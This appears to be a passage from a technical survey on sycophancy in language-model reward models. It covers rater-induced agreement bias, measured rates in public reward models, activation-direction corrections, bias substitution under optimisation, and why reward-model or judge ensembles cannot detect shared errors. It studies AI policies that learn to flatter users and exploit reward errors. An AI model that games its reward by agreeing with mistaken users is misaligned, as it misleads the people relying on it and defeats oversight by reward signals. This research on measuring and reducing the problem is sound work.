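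The reasoning behind Theorem 5's lower bound also gives an upper bound, so each such member's tilt must lie within ε / (δ(1 − δ)) of B. This limits how far apart the members can be. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 20% and 80%, each tilt is within 0.125 of B. If B = 0.405, every such member has a tilt between 0.28 and 0.53.

Training members on labels from different groups of raters changes the limit. Suppose four members' raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and a fifth member's raters prefer it 40% of the time. The mean tilt is 0.24, and at strength 5 agreement rises from 30% to 59%, compared with 76% if all five members had learned the 60% preference. The median is unaffected by the fifth member and still gives 76%. Under the minimum, the result depends on how the scores are centred. If each member's average score over the starting model's answers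 is zero, agreement falls to 16%. If agreeing and non-agreeing answers are weighted equally in the centring, it stays at 30%. The choice of aggregation rule therefore makes a large difference here, which it could not when all the members had learned the same preference.

The members can also differ by design. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains an ensemble so that the share of members preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it. This objective applies to the whole ensemble, so the members don't need to converge on one reward. Ensembles of two to four members matched the annotators' votes more closely than is possible for any single reward model that always picks one winner, and ensembles of eight contained clearly distinct reward models. If 60% of annotators preferred an answer that agreed with the user, about 60% of the members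 in a well-fitted ensemble would too. A majority vote among the members would still choose that answer, but the ensemble would preserve the minority's view.

Finally, B may be negative, because the raters prefer corrections or because they strongly reject a few agreeing answers. Every member then learns to prefer corrections, and more data makes that preference more reliable, which helps the developer.

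### Tilt in three public reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's view to factual questions from existing test sets. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Most versions had about 800 to 1,000 questions.

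The researchers had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt. For 64 of them, they told it to support the user's stance and never correct it. For the other 64, they told it to put accuracy first and say when the user was wrong. They repeated this with a second language model so that the results would not depend on one model's writing style. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

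The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when the user suggested an answer. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model was no less likely to give the agreeing answer the higher reward.

On the other 60–70% of prompts, the tilt was negative and the reward models scored the correction higher. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 2's reward model scored truthful answers higher on balance, with frequent exceptions. It does not support the stronger claim that reward models generally score flattery above truth.

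The percentages are also uncertain because the instructions affected more than the answers' accuracy. An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer and more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tilt could reflect a preference for an encouraging style, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts were poor tests of sycophancy. In one randomly chosen example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

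The similar rates don't show whether an ensemble would help, because the reward models could have favoured agreement on the same prompts or on different ones. Suppose the raters' preference gives every prompt a tilt of −0.2, where a positive tilt favours agreement, and each reward model adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each model would favour agreement on 31% of prompts, but the mean of five models would do so on only 13%. If the raters favoured agreement on 31% of prompts and the models had learned this accurately, the mean would also favour it on 31%. A researcher would have to compare the reward models prompt by prompt to tell these cases apart.

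### Whether tilt predicts behaviour

The second experiment tested whether the measured tilt predicts what happens under optimisation. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts into those with positive and those with negative tilt. They then drew answers from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with no special instructions to agree or disagree, and used the same reward model to select the best of n.

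As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with negative tilt. This matches the theory's prediction and suggests that the tilt measured on answers written deliberately to agree or to correct carries over to answers that a model writes normally. The test is fairly modest, though, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to select the answers. A reward model that scores agreement higher in one set of answers would be expected to do so in another.

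They also compared the Llama model with an existing PPO-trained version of it, and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic across all the prompts. Theorem 2 allows this even though most prompts had negative tilt. Suppose 65% of prompts have a tilt of −0.2 and the starting model agrees on them 5% of the time, while 35% have a tilt of +0.2 and the model agrees on them 40% of the time. Weak optimisation would then increase sycophancy overall, because a tilt of the same size changes the model's agreement rate more on the second set. Another possible explanation is that the PPO version was trained on a different reward signal from the one used to measure the tilt.

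Neither experiment involved human raters, so B is unknown for these prompts. The results support the claim that a tilted reward makes the policy more sycophantic, but they do not test whether the raters' preference tilts the reward. Testing that would require having many raters judge the same mixed pairs and training several reward models on labels from the same population. If the argument is right, the models' tilts should move closer to B as the number of labels grows, and averaging the models should reduce only the scatter around B.

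## Agreement bias measured in five reward models

A reward model may give a user's wrong answer a high score because it rewards agreement or because it cannot identify the right answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in five public reward models. They report a rate for each model, so we can at least ask how the five would behave as an ensemble.

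### Only questions the model gets right

The test used about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four collections: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench).

Each reward model first scored the possible answers to a question without any opinion from the user. The question counted for that model only if the correct answer got the highest score. The researchers then added a line in which the user suggested either a wrong answer or the right one, and checked whether the model favored the suggested answer.

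The restriction matters because deferring to the user can be sensible when a model does not know the answer, but is much harder to defend when the model had the right answer until the user suggested a wrong one.

Three of the reward models come from Skywork. They share a training pipeline but start from different networks: two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. The fourth, from AllenAI, also starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

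| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The uncertainty intervals extend less than one percentage point either way, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between models.

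The second column is a useful check on the first. DeBERTa chose the right answer to all of its questions without help, yet it abandoned that answer 40% of the time when the user suggested it. Flattery can't explain those changes. DeBERTa's choices seem to change whenever the prompt changes, which probably also explains some of its 63.3%.

Chance could explain this, because the restriction doesn't exclude answers that are right by luck. Suppose a model can reliably answer 20% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets a quarter of the rest right, which is another 20% of all questions, so half of its correct answers are due to chance. In another of the paper's tests, DeBERTa picked the correct one of two maths solutions 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

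The AllenAI model is a clearer case of a preference for agreement. It almost never rejects a right suggestion, so its choices are not erratic, but it accepts more than half of the wrong ones. But it might favour any answer that appears in the prompt, whoever proposed it. Testing it on prompts that mention the wrong answer without attributing it to the user would help to distinguish this from a preference for agreement.

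### One training pipeline, three rates

The three Skywork models favored wrong suggestions at rates from 23.7% to 43.1%, so shared training data does not determine how strong the bias is. The larger Qwen model's rate was 19 points lower than the smaller one's, while the two 8-billion-parameter models differed by only 7 points. Model size therefore seems to matter more than model family, though three models are limited evidence.

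The two columns together imply that if half of the users' suggestions were right, the Skywork models would side with the user 60%, 60% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an ideal model. By this measure, the three are about equally inclined to agree, and they differ mainly in how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

One would expect this if all three had learned a similar preference for agreement from their data, while their knowledge depended on the underlying network. In that case, an ensemble could fill gaps in individual members' knowledge but would keep the preference. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because DeBERTa, which was trained differently, also comes out at 62%, and the AllenAI model at 79%.

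### A vote among the five

The paper reports how often each model errs, but not how often several err on the same question. Its question sets also differ by model, because a question counts only for the models that answered it correctly. The calculations below are therefore an illustration. They treat the five rates as if they came from one set of questions and give each model one vote for or against a wrong suggestion.

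If the models erred independently, at least three of the five would err on about 38% of questions, and all five would err on about 1%. The 38% is the sum of the probabilities of the 16 combinations in which three or more models err, each calculated by multiplying the models' individual probabilities.

At the other extreme, the errors could be nested, meaning that whenever a better model errs, every worse model errs too. The majority then errs exactly when the third-best model does, which is 43% of the time. All five err whenever the best one does, which is about 24% of the time.

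| | Majority sides with a wrong suggestion | All five side with it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 38% | 1% |
| Nested errors | 43% | 24% |

The best single model errs on 24% of questions. In both cases, an equal vote does worse than the larger Skywork Qwen model alone, because the vote gives DeBERTa equal weight.

Neither case limits how often the majority could be wrong. On an average question, 2.19 of the five models err. If exactly three models erred whenever any did, the majority would be wrong on 73% of questions. If two models usually erred and all five occasionally did, it would be wrong on only 6%. The individual error rates are compatible with anything in between. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an earlier result that even the correlation between each pair of models does not determine how often all of them are wrong together.

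Removing the two worst models helps only to a limited extent. If the errors of the three remaining Skywork models were independent, a vote among them would be wrong 24.5% of the time, about as often as the best of them alone. If their errors were nested, the vote would be wrong 30.8% of the time. These three are also the least likely of the five models to have independent errors, given their common training.

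A developer could use only the best model, or give it more weight. But to identify it, the developer needs questions with known answers in which the user suggests a false one. Held-out preference labels might not identify the best model if the raters themselves favoured agreement.

The same majority vote works well when the suggestion is correct. Most of the models rarely reject correct suggestions, so if their errors were independent, a majority would reject one only about 1% of the time, compared with 14% for the average model.

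### Where the models differ

Fein and colleagues also give the rates for each collection of questions, which offer a little evidence about how the errors overlap. The Skywork Llama model sided with fewer wrong suggestions than the larger Qwen model on PlausibleQA (11.7% against 19.5%) but far more on the maths problems (51.0% against 25.2%). The AllenAI model was more sycophantic than the small Qwen model on three collections but less so on PlausibleQA. If the errors were strictly nested across all the questions, the models would rank in the same order in every collection. They don't, so an ensemble would have at least some differences to use.

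Whether a vote could use them depends heavily on the questions. The next table repeats the calculation for the collections with the models' highest and lowest average rates.

| Rate of siding with a wrong suggestion | Maths problems | PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| Average of the five models | 59.7% | 29.9% |
| Majority, independent errors | 69.6% | 14.5% |
| Majority, nested errors | 59.6% | 26.5% |

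On PlausibleQA, independent errors would make the vote about twice as reliable as the average model, and almost as good as the best one. On the maths problems, independent errors would make the vote less reliable, because four of the five models side with the user more than half the time. A majority vote among raters strengthens the error in the same way when most of them favour agreement. The rates may be high partly because a reward model must score a bare numerical answer without working through the problem, which leaves the user's suggestion as a relatively strong clue.

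A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 chat models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions. When models failed, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. No user had suggested that option, so this is shared error rather than flattery.

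Most reward-model ensembles combine scores instead of votes, but these five models' scores would need rescaling first. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers was about 20 points for one Skywork model, 2.8 for the AllenAI model and 0.005 for DeBERTa. A plain mean would depend mostly on the Skywork models, and DeBERTa would have almost no effect. That would help in this case, but the size of a model's scores is unrelated to its resistance to flattery. After rescaling, a mean could do better than a vote if the models that favored agreement with the user did so by small margins, but the published rates do not show the margins.

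### Removing an agreement direction

If combining reward models leaves the preference in place, one could try to take it out of each model separately. Fein and colleagues attempted this without retraining. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the final-layer activation h, and a small output layer turns h into a score. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, the researchers took a difference between average activations, here to find a direction p for agreement with a user's suggestion. They scaled it to length 1 and removed it from every activation:

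h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the activation points in the agreement direction. If the output layer is linear, with weights w, the answer's score changes by

−(p·h)(w·p).

When the model rewards agreement, w·p is positive, so answers whose activations show stronger agreement lose more reward. The formula has no term for whether the user was right.

To measure the downside of the removal, the researchers again recorded how often each model abandoned a right answer for a user's wrong one. They also recorded how often a user's right suggestion corrected a model that had got the question wrong on its own. The table gives averages before and after the removal. Each of the four collections counts equally, so the starting rates differ a little from those in the first table.

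| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion after being right | Accepts a right suggestion after being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |

Removing the direction made every model follow fewer wrong suggestions on average, but every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The AllenAI model lost 54 points of useful agreement and only 2 points of harmful agreement. On the maths problems, it followed wrong suggestions more often after the removal, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%.

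For the larger Skywork Qwen model, the removal prevents about 7.5 errors in every 100 cases where the model is right and the user is wrong, but causes about 18 in every 100 cases where the user is right and the model is wrong. If both errors are equally bad, the removal is worthwhile when the first kind of case is at least 2.4 times as common as the second, which is plausible for an accurate reward model whose users are often mistaken. For the AllenAI model, the first kind would have to be about 31 times as common. This calculation leaves out cases where the user and the model are both right or both wrong, as well as any effect on other kinds of prompts.

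### Why useful agreement went too

Fein and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models represent agreement. They trained a linear classifier to tell, from a model's final-layer activations, whether an answer agreed with a correct claim or an incorrect one. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five reward models, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. Similar classifiers for telling long answers from short ones had AUCs from 0.84 to 1.00.

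If the two kinds of agreement look nearly the same at the final layer, subtracting one direction there cannot remove the bad kind without also removing the good. The two may be easier to separate in earlier layers. In a 30-billion-parameter chat model, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims pointed in almost the same direction in the early layers. By layer 25 the two directions were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity of about 0.07, where 1 would mean identical), and from layer 30 they partly realigned. Strengthening the direction for false agreement in that model changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed other behaviours by about one point.

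That suggests trying the correction in a reward model's middle layers, using a direction that separates false agreement from true agreement instead of agreement from disagreement. This might not work, because the chat model was much larger and the experiment used simple questions that it could answer correctly. If a reward model cannot distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, no layer will have a direction that separates false agreement from true agreement.

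An earlier method changes the reward model's score instead of its activations. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trained a probe to detect sycophancy in open reward models, then combined the original reward with a penalty based on the probe's output, giving the original reward more weight. Best-of-n selection with the new reward reduced sycophancy. But this doesn't show that useful agreement survived, and the results of Fein and colleagues are a reason to measure both sycophancy and useful agreement.

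Retraining can also increase reward models' disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs by rewriting rejected answers to make them more sycophantic, then finetuned reward models to prefer the other answer in each pair. The models then disagreed with the human majority on 44.4% of test pairs, up from 40.6%. They call this overcorrection because, before finetuning, the models already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

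### A bias can move elsewhere

A correction can work on a fixed set of answers and still cause problems once a policy optimises against the corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in the answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels. How often the policy gave in to users did not change significantly.

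Something similar could happen with a penalty on agreement, because agreement correlates with other features of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward that penalised agreement might therefore also push a policy towards longer answers, and a penalty on length could favour replies that take the user's side.

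They proved that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can have either result, depending on the policy developers start from. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers alongside their quality. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found too little reported about any of them to establish success by this standard. Fein and colleagues tested their length correction under best-of-n, but their results for the agreement direction come only from fixed answers.

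### No direct test of an ensemble

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that compared the sycophancy of a reward-model ensemble with that of its members. One may exist, but several studies that had most of what the comparison requires did not include it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had four reward models with base networks from two families, but they averaged the models' rates instead of combining their scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into some of the answers in a preference dataset (40%, for instance), so that reward models might learn to rely on it. It mainly compares its method with an ordinary reward model and one other method of reducing bias. Training five ordinary models on the same data with different seeds and averaging their scores would be a small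 addition, and a demanding test of the ensemble because every member would see the same misleading phrase.

A quicker test could use the five models of Fein and colleagues without any training. It would need a set of questions that all the models answer correctly when no answer is suggested. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used such a set for chat models: 1,000 MMLU questions that every model answered correctly before a simulated user challenged the answer. For reward models, a researcher would add the same wrong suggestion to each question and record which models favored the suggested answer on each one. It would be best to leave out DeBERTa, because requiring it to be right would discard many questions that the other four can answer.

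The researcher could then combine the members' scores by vote, rescaled mean and minimum, and compare each version of the ensemble with its best member on the same questions. The test should include correct user suggestions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an ensemble that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

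## What disagreement between reward models can and cannot reveal

Developers can measure how often a reward model sides with a mistaken user by testing it on questions with known answers. Praise, personal advice and disputed opinions usually have no answer key, so a developer may have only the ensemble members' scores to go on. Disagreement between members can reveal some errors, but in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 2026 preprint, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab find that these are the errors that averaging already reduces. Agreement between members therefore doesn't rule out other errors.

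### How much averaging removes

Earlier examples split each member's error into a shared part and a member-specific part. Correlation describes the same thing with a single number. Suppose J members score a randomly drawn answer, and their errors e₁, …, e_J each average zero and have variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The error of the mean score is (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. To get the variance of the sum, add up the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances between different members, each of which averages ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

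Var(mean error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as members join. The second grows towards ρσ², and no number of members can bring the variance below that.

Independent members would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent ones that would do as well as the actual ensemble:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

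This is the formula that turned 1,000 raters into 48 in the section on human labels. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ.

| Average correlation | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.65, an ensemble of five reward models is equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and an ensemble of a thousand to only 1.54. The 0.65 is a rough figure from one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, which used two reward models and 120 prompts.

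Best-of-n selection makes the remaining error more harmful because it favors answers that the ensemble overrates. If the ensemble's mean error follows a bell curve with variance v, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, ignoring any constant added to every answer's score. When each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and n = 64, this limit is 2.9 points for a single model. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.3 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.4 if their errors have a correlation of 0.65.

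The selected answer can also be worse than the best one available, by at most twice this amount on average. To be selected, it must score at least as high as the best answer, so the gap in quality can be no larger than the difference between the two answers' errors. Both limits grow slowly with the number of candidates. Squaring that number raises them by about 41%.

These guarantees hold only if the errors average to zero over the answers being searched. Reinforcement learning can break that condition, since a policy that learns from the scores may move towards answers that every model in the ensemble scores too highly. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average to zero after each step, and they don't claim that policy training satisfies this.

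### Why a high effective number is not reassuring

A low effective number is a warning, but a high one is little evidence that the members don't share a bias toward flattery, because the formula averages over every kind of error. Suppose five members each have independent errors with a variance of 1, caused by quirks about length, tone and relevance. Every member also adds 0.2 points to answers that agree with the user and subtracts 0.2 from answers that correct the user, and the two kinds of answer are equally common. This shared error has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between members' errors is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The effective number is then 4.3 out of 5, even though all five members favor agreement.

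Every member still rewards agreement 0.4 points more than it should. If the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good, ideal training at optimisation strength 5 would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, almost exactly as in the earlier example of raters with a 60% preference. The shared error is small compared with the members' individual quirks, but it always favours agreement, and its effect accumulates during training.

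A developer could calculate the correlation between ensemble members on flattery alone by comparing how much higher each member scores answers that agree with the user to the difference that true quality would justify. But the developer doesn't know the answers' true quality.

### The part that disagreement measures

Disagreement, the variance of the members' scores for one answer, depends only on how far each score lies from their mean. If member j's error is c + u_j, where c is the shared part, then subtracting the mean removes c from every member, along with the true quality. Only the u_j are left. For independent u_j with variance Var(u), this gives

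- Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The first line includes all of the shared error's variance, and the second includes none of it. Together, the two lines add up to the variance of a single member's error, Var(c) + Var(u). With five members and a correlation of 0.65, the mean retains 72% of that variance, and the other 28% appears as disagreement between members.

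High disagreement can therefore accompany a reliable mean, and low disagreement an unreliable one. The next table gives two invented ensembles of five members.

| | Shared error variance | Member-specific error variance | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble B | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Ensemble A's members agree ten times as closely as the other ensemble's, but its mean error has four times the variance. Someone who chose the ensemble whose members agree more closely would therefore choose the worse one.

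The formula for disagreement, like the penalties described earlier, assumes that the members share a zero point for each prompt.

### One set of scores, two explanations

It might still be possible to detect the shared error by some cleverer analysis of the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that it isn't, unless the analyst brings in outside evidence or makes further assumptions. The proof takes only a few steps:

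1. Write each member's score for an answer as true quality plus that member's error.
2. Choose any number h for each answer, positive for some and negative for others, so that it averages zero over the answers to a prompt.
3. Add h to the true quality of each answer.
4. Subtract the same h from every member's error for that answer.
5. The two changes cancel, so every member gives every answer the same score as before.

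Adding an amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting h from every reward model's error leaves the scores unchanged, along with anything calculated from them, including their mean, minimum, disagreement and correlations. Adding reward models or scoring more answers doesn't help separate true quality from shared error, because the same h can be subtracted from a new model's error too.

For flattery, suppose three members score an agreeing and a correcting answer to each of many prompts.

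| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three members | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 |
| First explanation: true quality | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First explanation: errors | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Second explanation: true quality | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second explanation: errors | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.1, −0.9, −1.0 |

The first explanation is that the agreeing answers are better and the members' small errors cancel out. The second is that the corrections are better and all three members overrate agreement by about a point. If raters favour agreement, the second explanation is natural, since Shapira and colleagues showed how that preference biases the reward. But users are sometimes right, and in those cases a good ensemble would behave as the first explanation describes.

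The result concerns only the scores. A person can still recognise an answer that confirms a wrong sum by checking the sum, which gives evidence about quality that doesn't come from the ensemble's members. The limit matters more for praise and personal advice, and for any automatic monitor that uses only the scores.

Developers can use assumptions in place of evidence. Afrin and Shihab cite a method called CARE, which treats judges' scores as a mixture of quality and shared distractions and can separate the two if that description has the right structure. A developer could also assume that agreeing with the user never makes an answer better. That would settle the question, but it would also penalise answers that agree with users who are right.

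### When a penalty for disagreement helps

Many ensembles subtract a multiple of the members' disagreement from their mean score. The error the members share does not affect their disagreement, so this penalty can reduce flattery only if the members happen to disagree more about flattering answers than about honest ones.

Suppose an answer that agrees with the user has a mean score of 1.0 and one that corrects the user has a mean of 0.9, and the ensemble subtracts the standard deviation of its members' scores from each mean.

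| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer | Lead of the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After the penalty, if the spreads are 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After the penalty, if the spreads are 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The penalty makes the agreeing answer's lead five times as large in one case and reverses it in the other. If the two answers have equal spreads, the lead stays the same. A penalty with weight w reverses the order only if the agreeing answer has the larger spread and w times the difference in spread is larger than its lead.

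There are arguments that ensemble members will disagree more about corrections, and arguments that they will disagree more about flattery. Seeing that an answer agrees with the user is easy, but judging whether a correction is right takes knowledge, which varies between members. Their scores for corrections might therefore vary more, and a penalty on disagreement would then favour flattery. On the other hand, a strongly optimised policy may produce gushing answers unlike anything in the training data. The members would have to extrapolate to score those answers, and might disagree about them more than about corrections.

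The choice of zero point also matters, because it determines how the members' disagreement about the agreeing answer's lead divides between the two answers. Suppose developers set each member's average score over the starting policy's answers to zero, and each member gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. If a share p of the starting policy's answers agree, and the members' leads have a standard deviation of s, the spreads are

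- (1 − p)s for agreeing answers
- ps for correcting answers.

The more common kind of answer has the smaller spread, because the zero point lies closer to it. With s = 0.8, a policy that agrees 75% of the time produces the spreads of 0.2 and 0.6 in the table's middle row, and one that agrees 25% of the time produces those in the last row. In this simple case, the penalty favors the kind of answer the policy already gave most often, somewhat as a KL penalty does. It would help an honest starting policy stay honest and make a sycophantic one worse. If the two kinds of answer carried equal weight in the zero point, their spreads would be equal and the penalty would not change how the answers rank.

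All of this requires members that disagree about flattery. If they have all learned nearly the same lead, s is close to zero and the penalty has little effect. The five public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did differ, favouring a wrong suggestion on maths problems at rates ranging from 25% to 87%. Members trained on the same labels may differ less. Measuring the spread separately for agreeing and correcting answers would be an easy way to check this before relying on a penalty to reduce flattery.

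### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement might still be a useful guide to the errors it can detect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They finetuned each ensemble from one pretrained network with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started with a different random output layer and trained on a different sample of the comparisons, in which each comparison was randomly counted twice or left out.

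They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons were worth labelling, a common approach called active learning. If members disagree about a pair, a human label for it should be more useful for training. They used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, taking the most informative of 16 random candidates each time. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on 4,096 random comparisons. Two other selection methods did no better.

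To find out why, they needed to know the ensemble's errors exactly, so they trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them to train ensembles. For each pair of summaries, they then compared the members' disagreement with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

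Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. This is also why finetune ensembles did worse than pretrain ensembles in the Google experiments. Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation, and disagreement may predict error better on other tasks.

The test overstated how well disagreement detects flattery, because the model used as ground truth had learned from human raters, as had the gold models in earlier experiments. Any bias the raters shared therefore counted as correct, and the correlation of 0.36 describes only errors in predicting the raters' judgments.

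The ensembles' probabilities were also well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not make an ensemble trustworthy, because one that correctly predicts that 60% of raters will prefer a flattering answer will still reward flattery.

Afrin and Shihab tried using disagreement to choose training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs for the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and another on pairs for randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge scored the first policy higher in all three repetitions, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps.

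A developer might also send answers with high disagreement to human reviewers and accept the rest. This can catch answers that one member scored wrongly. But an answer that every member overrates because it flatters the user would pass without review, and reviewers might spend their time on honest but difficult answers.

### What unanimous judges are worth

Chat models that act as judges allow a larger test of the same mathematics, since there are many of them and plenty of human labels to compare with their verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

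The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Very little of this gap arose because some items were harder for every judge.

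The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. That is hundreds of times the rate of about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable on this task than split votes, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

Kohli found no easy way to make the judges more independent. Changing the prompt wording or label order had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, apparently because the best judges fail on the same hard items. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, nine judges gave 1.99 effective votes.

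Weighting the judges' votes didn't help much either. A method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone was right 70.7% of the time on the original task, slightly less often than the plain majority. Weights based on known answers raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

Adding more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same kind of task and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also show that this number depends on what the panel is for. The 32 judges matched the full range of human answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people would. They were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied their departures from the human answers were.

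A more varied panel of judges can even be less accurate. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which a panel of four becomes 14% more varied while its squared error grows by 25%. But when they started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, the new panels were both more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another. They needed human labels to choose the replacements, so the improvement didn't come from the judges' votes alone.

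A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is small. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts that amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how much better that member is than the rest, which the effective number doesn't measure.

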